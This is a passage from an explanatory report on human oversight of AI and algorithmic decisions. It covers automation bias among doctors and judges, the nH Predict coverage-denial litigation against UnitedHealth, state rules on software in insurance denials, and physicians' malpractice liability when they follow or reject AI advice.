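The formula compares a person using the model with the model alone. Many experiments test only whether people do better with the model than without it, which is a separate question. The formula also weights all mistakes equally, though missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. And a doctor choosing among many diagnoses can reject a wrong one and still pick another wrong one.

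### Doctors who followed wrong advice

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), measured something close to c. In it, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

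A missing warning can mislead people too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.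 About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group was right in about 62% of the altered ones. So the physicians often reached the right diagnosis despite the wrong advice, though some may have done so because they didn't read it.

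### Doctors and good advice

Under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice, can be just as harmful. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews older laboratory experiments in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, from 2019, people who received the advice were more accurate than people who did not, but they were significantly less accurate than the algorithm and would have done better by following its advice every time.

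Something similar may have happened in a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews. They gave 50 US physicians complex written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have got worse answers because they wrote worse prompts than the researchers. The trial did not test either explanation.

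Doctors have made much better use of AI in screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their workload was 44% lower. The false-positive rate did not increase, and the number of cancers that appeared between screenings was no higher. The trial did not measure how often radiologists corrected the AI, but it shows that doctors can get better results with AI in practice even if wrong advice can mislead them in experiments.

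Sánchez suggests a plausible reason for the difference between the two tasks. A radiologist can check a flagged area by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis in a complex case requires much the same reasoning as making it. None of these trials tested this idea directly.

### Judges and risk scores

The best evidence on judges comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The trial used a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, which is based on a person's age and criminal history. A second formula turns the score into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. The judge received the score and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 bail hearings.

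The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 24.5% when the judge had. The recommendation therefore influenced some decisions but did not make them significantly more accurate.

Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody can observe how people who had to pay bail would have behaved if the judge had released them without it. The trial's design avoids part of this problem. The number of people who needlessly faced cash bail equals everyone who would have behaved well without it, minus those the judge released without it who did behave well. Nobody knows how many people would have behaved well without cash bail, but random assignment makes their share about the same in both halves of the trial. That share cancels out when the researchers subtract one half's error rate from the other's, so they can estimate the difference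 without knowing either rate.

The judge's overrides were useful in Dane County. Following the recommendation every time would have produced more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, and would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. However, the judge also made fewer prediction errors when deciding without the score than always following the recommendation would have produced.

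Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues. Some judges outperformed an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, while others overrode it less successfully. The more successful judges seemed to make better use of facts that the algorithm did not have. For example, they were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct.

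### Recruiters and lenders

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either one. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the discriminatory AI, and the fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

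The EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission team behind the study, reported that the overseers largely ignored the advice. Their overrides did not depend on whether the AI was fair. This resembles the case where b equals c, although a hiring decision rarely has one right answer.

Other people have followed biased advice much more closely. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without AI, but picked the candidates favoured by a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time.

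A better model can also make people less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a 2026 paper on gender bias in recruiting, describes an earlier experiment on "falling asleep at the wheel". With higher-quality AI, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones, and they benefited more from lower-quality AI. An employer who buys a more accurate model therefore can't assume that b and c will stay the same.

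### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that governments should stop relying on human oversight to make flawed algorithms safe. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that a human keep discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight.

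Governments can meet the letter of the first kind of rule by giving a human a token role. The second gives people discretion, which Green thinks they usually use badly. The third requires them to override the algorithm when necessary, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. Green cites evidence that people often override good advice, that explanations can make them trust bad advice more, and that automation bias persists after training. Governments also tend to buy algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

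Green's second objection is that oversight rules legitimise tools that governments should not have bought. An agency can praise a tool's accuracy when it works and blame the operator when it fails. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An investigator using such a system would have to reject almost every match, so it is reasonable to ask why the department gave investigators the matches.

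Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. Agencies could adopt the algorithm only after the public reviewed this evidence and gave its approval. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green would leave the decision entirely to people.

People with the final say can sometimes correct a model's mistakes. In Dane County, the judge's overrides produced better results than the score would have alone, and Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find little sign that judges generally rely too much on risk scores. But the wide variation in results between places supports Green's proposal, because an agency can't know whether its own staff will improve a model's decisions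 until somebody tests them.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, are more hopeful, though they accept that oversight fails easily. They point out that oversight can mean taking over when a system breaks down, catching particular errors, or having a person and an AI work together to get better results than either could alone. The last is the most demanding, and not every hospital needs it. The overseers they describe also include people who monitor many decisions at once, such as a safety officer checking whether a model's performance has changed.

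The Epic Sepsis Model shows why this wider monitoring matters. Hundreds of US hospitals used it to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez describes an independent evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, so they had no good way to measure either error rate, and better training would not have solved that.

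### Do the proposed remedies work?

Explaining a model's recommendations, once considered the obvious remedy, does not always help people catch its mistakes. In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of recommendations that were sometimes wrong. According to Fischer's *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems* (2024), explanations did not help them recognise the wrong recommendations, and their choices became less accurate. In other experiments in 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

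The much fuller explanations that newer language models can give don't necessarily help either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a study in which physicians answered again after seeing a model's output, and once more after seeing its reasoning. Misleading answers often left the physicians' performance unchanged or made it worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates were too imprecise to show its size.

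Making people think before they see the advice has worked better. Fischer describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that delayed the AI's explanation, showed it only on request, or withheld it until the person had decided. These approaches could reduce over-reliance, but participants liked the most effective ones least. A bank that asks officers for a provisional answer before showing them the score should therefore expect complaints.

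The evidence for or against training is weak. In the trial in Pakistan, physicians could still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

A later trial tested a more specific warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

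The result is promising, but much of the benefit may have come from a second opinion rather than from physicians' better judgment. If the other models share ChatGPT's mistake, a green light could make a doctor more confident in the wrong answer.

Selective referral means sending people only the cases where their judgment is likely to help. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and its supplier can identify 200 doubtful cases in advance. The model is right in 116 of the doubtful cases and 784 of the other 800. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the model's mistakes but wrongly changes 6% of its correct answers would, by checking only the doubtful cases, correct about 34 mistakes and add about seven. The number of correct decisions would rise to about 927. If the same reviewer checked all 1,000 cases, it would fall to 886.

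The example assumes that the reviewer does as well on doubtful cases as on others, but doubtful cases may be hard for people too. It also leaves 16 mistakes unchecked, and the other 800 decisions could count as solely automated under EU data protection law. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) explores the reverse approach, in which a person makes every decision and the system gives advice only when it is likely to help.

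No intervention works reliably across settings. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. The interventions helped in seven experiments, made things worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

### What changes b and c

A general warning to distrust the model can lead reviewers to override more of its right advice as well as more of its wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that attempts to prevent automation bias may lead people to discount good advice. If both override rates rise by five percentage points for the 90% accurate model, accuracy falls by four percentage points. A useful intervention therefore has to help reviewers tell right advice from wrong.

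Time and workload affect whether people with the final say can correct the model's mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier list workload, task complexity, tiredness, poor interfaces and a lack of accountability for the outcome among the causes of automation bias. The deployer controls many of these, although Article 14 of the AI Act makes the supplier responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of the bias. More time is not always enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case and still followed some of the planted errors.

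Feedback can improve both rates, but many jobs provide little of it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well in one experiment where they immediately learned whether each prediction was right, but considerably worse in studies without that feedback. A loan officer who overrides a low score and approves the applicant will eventually find out whether the applicant repays, but one who overrides a high score and refuses the applicant never will, so mistaken refusals are much harder to learn from.

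The best reason for a person to override a model is relevant information that the model lacks. The successful judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seemed to have found such information. But people can also give too much weight to whatever is most noticeable. In Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail decisions, judges were too lenient towards high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. The judges were giving too much weight to the charges, which the algorithm also had.

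### From the laboratory to the workplace

Laboratory studies are good at showing that a particular mistake can happen, because the researchers know which advice is wrong, but they are much worse at showing how often it happens at work. The two trials with ChatGPT planted errors in half the cases, and the mammography experiment planted them in 30%. Doctors who rarely see errors might stop looking for them, or might notice one more easily because it is unusual, so the correction rates measured in these studies may not apply to a hospital.

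The participants and the information they get also differ from those in real decisions. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Volunteers predicting reoffending usually get a short, tidy list of relevant facts, while a judge gets police reports, victims' statements and arguments from both sides. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures such as trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often don't show when a clinical tool is useful to doctors.

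A short experiment also cannot show what happens to people's skills over months or years. In a study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. Differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the fall, since the study was not randomised. If the doctors lost some skill, they would probably also become worse at noticing what the AI had missed.

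Participants in an experiment can usually reject a model's advice without consequences. At work, an employer may set targets that punish disagreement, or the software may not let workers override the model. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers, including five in banking. The bankers' software approved or refused loans, and their job was to explain the result to customers. They had no authority to correct a mistake, even if they spotted one.

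## Who decided when an insurer's staff followed a length-of-stay estimate?

nH Predict is software that estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a company that manages this care for health insurers, built it, and a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families allege that the software, and not doctors, determined when UnitedHealth stopped paying for care. UnitedHealth replies that a doctor made every denial. Both could be partly right, because a doctor can sign a denial that began with the software's estimate.

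### From an estimate to a denial

The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract with Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people. After a fall or a stroke, a patient may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility. Medicare covers the stay only while the patient needs daily skilled care and cannot practically get it elsewhere, so someone must keep checking whether the patient still qualifies.

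nH Predict compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients, according to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). It then estimates the length of stay and a discharge date. The estimate becomes a recommendation once someone treats it as a reason to stop paying.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how staff use nH Predict's estimate. About 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities and use the estimate to plan for discharge and to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. At each review, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either authorises more days or refers the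 case to a medical director. Only the medical directors, about 122 doctors, may deny care, and UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

Even on this account, the estimate influences when someone asks whether to stop paying. If two patients have the same injury but estimates of 14 and 21 days, the first may face a review a week earlier, and more reviews overall. If each review had a 10% chance of wrongly ending coverage, a patient reviewed three times would have a 27% chance of losing it by mistake, even if no doctor ever saw the estimate.

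The two sides also disagree about who sees the estimate, which matters because a patient's own doctor would struggle to dispute it without seeing it. UnitedHealth Group says nH Predict gives information to facilities, patients and families as well as coordinators. The plaintiffs allege that staff rarely shared the reports and refused requests for them, calling the information proprietary.

### Frances Walter and the staff targets

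The best-known case involving nH Predict concerned a different insurer, Security Health Plan. In March 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder. In 2019, the algorithm estimated that she would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. On the 17th day, the insurer stopped paying. Her medical notes showed severe pain, and she could not dress herself, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

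Walter appealed. More than a year later, a federal judge hearing Medicare appeals found the insurer's conclusion that she could go home "at best, speculative" and held that she was owed payment for more than three weeks of care. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. The ruling shows that the denial was wrong but does not establish who was responsible. The timing suggests that the estimate influenced the denial, though a review scheduled for day 17 could have led to the same date.

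In November 2023, Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth managers had set targets for case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, and later within 1%. The plaintiffs repeat the 1% figure in their complaint and allege that UnitedHealth disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the estimates. UnitedHealth denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

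For Walter's estimate of 16.6 days, a 3% margin would be about 12 hours and a 1% margin about 4 hours. A manager might instead apply the target to a coordinator's whole caseload. For 20 patients with estimates totalling 340 days, 1% would allow 3.4 extra days. One patient who needed another week would use about twice that allowance, unless others left early.

Coordinators cannot deny care themselves, but a target would give them a reason to refer patients to a medical director near the estimated date instead of authorising more days. It could also make the software look more accurate than it is. If the software predicts a 17-day stay and the patient goes home when payment stops on day 17, the recorded stay matches the prediction.

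### What the plan documents promised

Gene Lokken, whose estate is the first named plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth paid for less than three weeks of his nursing home care that July, then found further days medically unnecessary. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, alleges that after each denial she asked which doctor had decided she no longer needed care, and that UnitedHealth refused to tell her.

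Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven state-law claims in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (February 2025), because the Medicare Act overrides state law on Medicare Advantage plans, except for laws on licensing and insurers' solvency. To decide whether UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith, for example, the court would have had to judge whether UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict was reasonable, and federal rules already govern how insurers make coverage decisions.

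Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". The judge could decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without setting any standard for coverage decisions. At this stage he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so he did not find that UnitedHealth had broken the promise.

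Patients must normally complete Medicare's four-level appeals process before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim let them proceed anyway, partly because they alleged that UnitedHealth made the process futile. The plaintiffs said the company issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got far enough to reach a court.

The case now depends on what "make decisions" means. If the decision is the final commitment to deny coverage, UnitedHealth can win by showing that a medical director made each one. If it includes whatever effectively settled the outcome, a medical director's signature is not enough, and the plaintiffs could argue that a doctor who approved denials because of the estimate had left the decision to the software. An EU court applying *SCHUFA* would ask whether the doctors drew strongly on the estimate, but the Minnesota court has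 to interpret a contract.

Under this wording, "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions, so UnitedHealth did not necessarily break its promise by giving nurses a large role. But the same sentence says that staff decide on the basis of "the appropriateness of care and service" and whether coverage exists, so even a doctor who looked only at the estimated discharge date would hardly be deciding as promised.

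In March 2025, UnitedHealth asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the promise tracks a Medicare regulation and that federal law should therefore override the contract claims too (UnitedHealth Group, *Letter from Defendants*, 2025). The judge refused that June, but limited the claims to breaches of the plan documents' terms. Patients can therefore sue over whether the insurer followed the process it described, but not over whether that process was reasonable, which gives insurers a reason to promise less in their plan documents.

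### Evidence about who decided

UnitedHealth wanted the parties to exchange evidence first on whether nH Predict had replaced doctors, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins declined to divide the process that way in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025). The company later objected to handing over care coordinators' performance measures, arguing that they were irrelevant because coordinators do not deny care. That objection makes sense only if the decision begins when a case reaches a medical director. If coordinators decide which cases doctors see, and when, their performance measures are among the most useful evidence in the dispute.

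On 9 March 2026, Elkins largely sided with the plaintiffs. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company had to produce

- pay and performance records for both coordinators and medical directors,
- documents analysing or discussing nH Predict,
- records of its internal AI review board,
- the names of the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

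Elkins refused requests for the software's source code and for all employees' disciplinary records. The plaintiffs can probably manage without the source code, because it would show how nH Predict calculates an estimate but not what a doctor did with it. The disciplinary records could have been more useful, since they might have shown whether anyone was fired for disagreeing with an estimate.

Elkins also allowed evidence from before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019. She noted a 2024 Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is suggestive, but because UnitedHealth adopted the software together with naviHealth's whole system of reviews, the increase alone cannot show which of them caused the extra denials. It also cannot show how many of those denials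 were wrong.

One way to test whether the estimated discharge date influences doctors is to compare patients in similar condition on the day of review, some before their estimated date and some after it. If doctors denied care much more often to patients past the date, the estimate would probably be influencing them, directly or through the coordinators' referrals. Showing that denials cluster around the date would not be enough, because coordinators use the estimate to schedule reviews, so denials would cluster there even if every doctor ignored it.

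A judge gave UnitedHealth until 29 April to produce the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In August the company asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which bars damages that would in effect replace a price a regulator has approved. It raised this defence because of how the plaintiffs measure their loss. One measure, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), is the extra premium members paid for a review process they did not get. On that theory, UnitedHealth could owe a member money for not having a human decide the claim, even if a human would also have denied it.

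Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September and extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The court had not yet certified a class when UnitedHealth filed its new answer on 4 September, so the case was not proceeding on behalf of other members. Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on 18 September.

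### What successful appeals prove

The plaintiffs say nH Predict has a "90% error rate", based on their allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand. UnitedHealth denies it. Even if the allegation is true, it covers only the denials that patients appealed, not all denials or all of the software's estimates.

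Across Medicare Advantage as a whole, patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for prior authorisation in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Out of 1,000 denials, that is about 120 appeals and nearly 100 reversals. The share of all denials that were wrong would be about 10% if the 880 that were not appealed were all right, and over 80% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The appeal figures are not enough to tell which is closer, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while some of the sickest may be unable to.

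The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but they take that figure from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans.

A reversal may reflect new records or a change in the patient's condition rather than a mistake by the first reviewer. An independent reviewer restored Kell's coverage on 27 September 2023 but upheld a later denial on 10 October. Both rulings could be right, since a patient may need skilled care one week and not the next.

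It is also hard to tell from a reversal who or what made the mistake, because a doctor could have wrongly denied the care without seeing nH Predict's estimate. Measuring the software's error would require comparing its estimates with how long patients needed care, including patients whose coverage nobody tried to end.

A high reversal rate is still evidence against an insurer, because it means other reviewers usually disagree with the denials that patients contest. An insurer that keeps losing appeals should find out why. Independent doctors could learn more by reviewing a random sample of denials, including ones nobody appealed, without seeing the estimates.

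### Rules on who may deny care

Medicare's rules require a Medicare Advantage insurer to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A doctor or another suitable health professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, Medicare's administrators told insurers that they could use software to help predict how long a patient would need care, but could not end coverage based on the prediction alone. Insurers must first reassess the patient's condition. They still seem to be allowed to use the prediction to choose the date of that reassessment.

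States have written similar rules for the insurers they regulate. Under California's SB 1120, only licensed doctors and other qualified professionals can deny care on grounds of medical necessity. The law also bars software used in these reviews from relying solely on data about groups of patients, which is close to what the plaintiffs say nH Predict did. Texas, Maryland, Nebraska and Arizona passed their own laws in 2025, two of which took effect in 2026.

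| Rule | In force since | Limit on software or duty on the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | January 2024 for the current wording on medical necessity | Base decisions on the individual patient; a suitable professional reviews denials |
| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | Software may not make a denial, even partly |
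| Maryland, HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny care or replace the health professional's role |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial and uses independent medical judgment |

Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer can cite almost any other reason in the file. Arizona's rule is better because it describes what the doctor has to do, but someone still has to check whether the doctor did it.

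These state laws would probably not have helped the *Lokken* plaintiffs, several of whom lived in California. The provision that defeated most of their claims also overrides state rules on how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions. A Californian protected by SB 1120 under one health plan can therefore lose that protection by switching to Medicare Advantage. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

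### When agreeing is easier

Requiring a doctor to make each denial changes little if doctors have no time to disagree with the software. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, another insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed this account and said its process sped up payment for routine tests and procedures. If the figures are right, the doctors signed these denials with almost no medical review.

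Doctors can still lean towards denial when they have longer to review each file. Suppose a medical director has 40 files to finish in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes for each. Approving more days means someone must review the patient again soon, while a denial closes the file unless the patient appeals. A tired doctor therefore has a reason to deny even without a bonus. That doctor may later take the blame for a process that managers designed, a position some researchers call a "moral crumple zone".

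Pay can have the same effect without openly rewarding denials. UnitedHealth has offered documents to show that it did not base medical directors' pay on the number or percentage of requests they approved or denied. That could be true even if coordinators had targets for length of stay. Federal rules for most employer health plans and most plans people buy themselves forbid insurers from basing reviewers' pay or promotion on how likely they are to support denials. An insurer could argue that a target of staying within 1% of an estimate is different because, as written, it discourages short stays as much as long ones.

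Requiring a doctor to sign denials still has some value, because a doctor has a licence to lose and can testify about what they read before signing. The plaintiffs will now learn the names of some doctors who signed. But legislators who want the doctor's judgment to matter also need to regulate the targets and workload of everyone who handles the case first, including coordinators who cannot deny care. Regulators could also ask insurers how often medical directors approve more days for patients who have passed their estimated discharge date. The rate may be low because coordinators approve the clearest cases themselves, but a rate near zero would be hard to reconcile with individual review.

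## When is a professional liable for following or rejecting a recommendation?

The plaintiffs in *Lokken* are suing an insurer over a promise in its plan documents. A patient whose doctor chose a harmful treatment would normally sue for negligence instead. The patient would have to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it by falling below the standard of care, and that the breach caused them harm.

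The parties rarely dispute the duty of care, because doctors owe it to everyone they treat. Causation is often harder to prove. If a radiologist carelessly overlooks bleeding in a patient's brain, but treatment would have come too late to prevent the damage anyway, the claim fails because the breach did not cause the harm.

The standard of care is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would do with the resources available. US courts have traditionally relied on medical experts' testimony about customary practice, though courts in some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would do. Either way, a doctor can choose the wrong treatment without being negligent. Courts also generally protect doctors who follow a "respectable minority" of their profession.

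Courts have seldom applied these rules to AI. Stanford HAI (2024) described the case law on AI in health care as sparse. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) still considered real negligence cases too few to study. Most of what we know about doctors' liability when they use AI therefore comes from legal analysis of hypothetical cases and from experiments with mock jurors.

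### The 2019 liability table

The best-known analysis is *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019). It sorts cases by whether the software's advice matches the standard of care, whether the advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it, which gives eight combinations. In the paper's example, a doctor consults software about the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The table below assumes that only two doses are possible and that the wrong one injures her.

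| Software recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Dose and result | Liable under current law? | If following the software became standard care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows | Standard, good | No | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects | Nonstandard, injury | Yes | Yes |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Standard, injury | No | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects | Nonstandard, good | No | No |
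| Nonstandard dose | Right | Follows | Nonstandard, good | No | No |
| Nonstandard dose | Right | Rejects | Standard, injury | No | Possibly |
| Nonstandard dose | Wrong | Follows | Nonstandard, injury | Yes | Probably not |
| Nonstandard dose | Wrong | Rejects | Standard, good | No | No |

Under current law, the doctor is liable in only two of the eight combinations. In both, the doctor gave the nonstandard dose and it injured the patient. Liability depends only on the dose and the result, regardless of what the software advised.

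This can discourage doctors from following good advice. Suppose the software recommends the nonstandard dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who always follows the recommendation injures 20 patients and could be liable to all of them, while one who always rejects it injures 80 and is liable to none. A doctor who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would therefore always reject it, even though this injures four times as many patients.

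Price and colleagues therefore concluded that the legally safest way to use medical AI was as "a confirmatory tool" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). Sara Gerke gave the same advice to Medical Economics six years later, in 2025. Confirmation has some value, since software that recommends the standard dose can stop a doctor from prescribing another one by mistake. But doctors who use AI only for confirmation lose the benefit of any advice that is better than usual practice.

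Fear of liability may also affect when doctors consult AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine (2023) describes a mathematical model by Dai and colleagues in which doctors overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. In the model, consulting AI about a very uncertain case is riskier because the doctor may reject advice that turns out to be right. If real doctors behave this way, they will tend to avoid AI in the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

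### If using AI becomes standard care

Two rows of the table could change if competent doctors generally came to follow such software. A doctor who followed wrong, nonstandard advice would have a defence, because colleagues would have done the same, while one who rejected correct, nonstandard advice could become liable for giving what used to be the standard dose.

According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected that following the software would become a defence before rejecting it became a source of liability. The "respectable minority" rule makes this order likely, because it would protect doctors who kept to the older practice for some time after most of their colleagues had changed. For a period, doctors could therefore be fairly safe whether they followed the software or the older standard.

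If AI becomes part of the standard of care, it will probably do so one tool and one specialty at a time. Regulatory clearance and professional guidelines would count as evidence of the standard, but what competent doctors do would matter most. Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that AI was not yet part of the standard of care but might be soon.

Even then, a doctor who followed the software's recommendation could be negligent, for example by giving the double dose of blood thinner in Xu's hypothetical case without checking the prescribing information.

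Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that if rejecting AI became legally risky, doctors would defer to it and gradually lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes. The fall in detection rates among Polish doctors after their clinics introduced AI gives this argument some support, although the fall could have other causes.

### Mock jurors and a chemotherapy dose

US juries decide whether a doctor was negligent in the malpractice cases that reach them, so their views can matter as much as legal scholars' predictions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the ovarian cancer example on a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the software recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg,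 and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In all four, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

About a third of participants failed comprehension questions about the story, which left 1,356 for the main analysis. Including those who failed did not change the conclusions.

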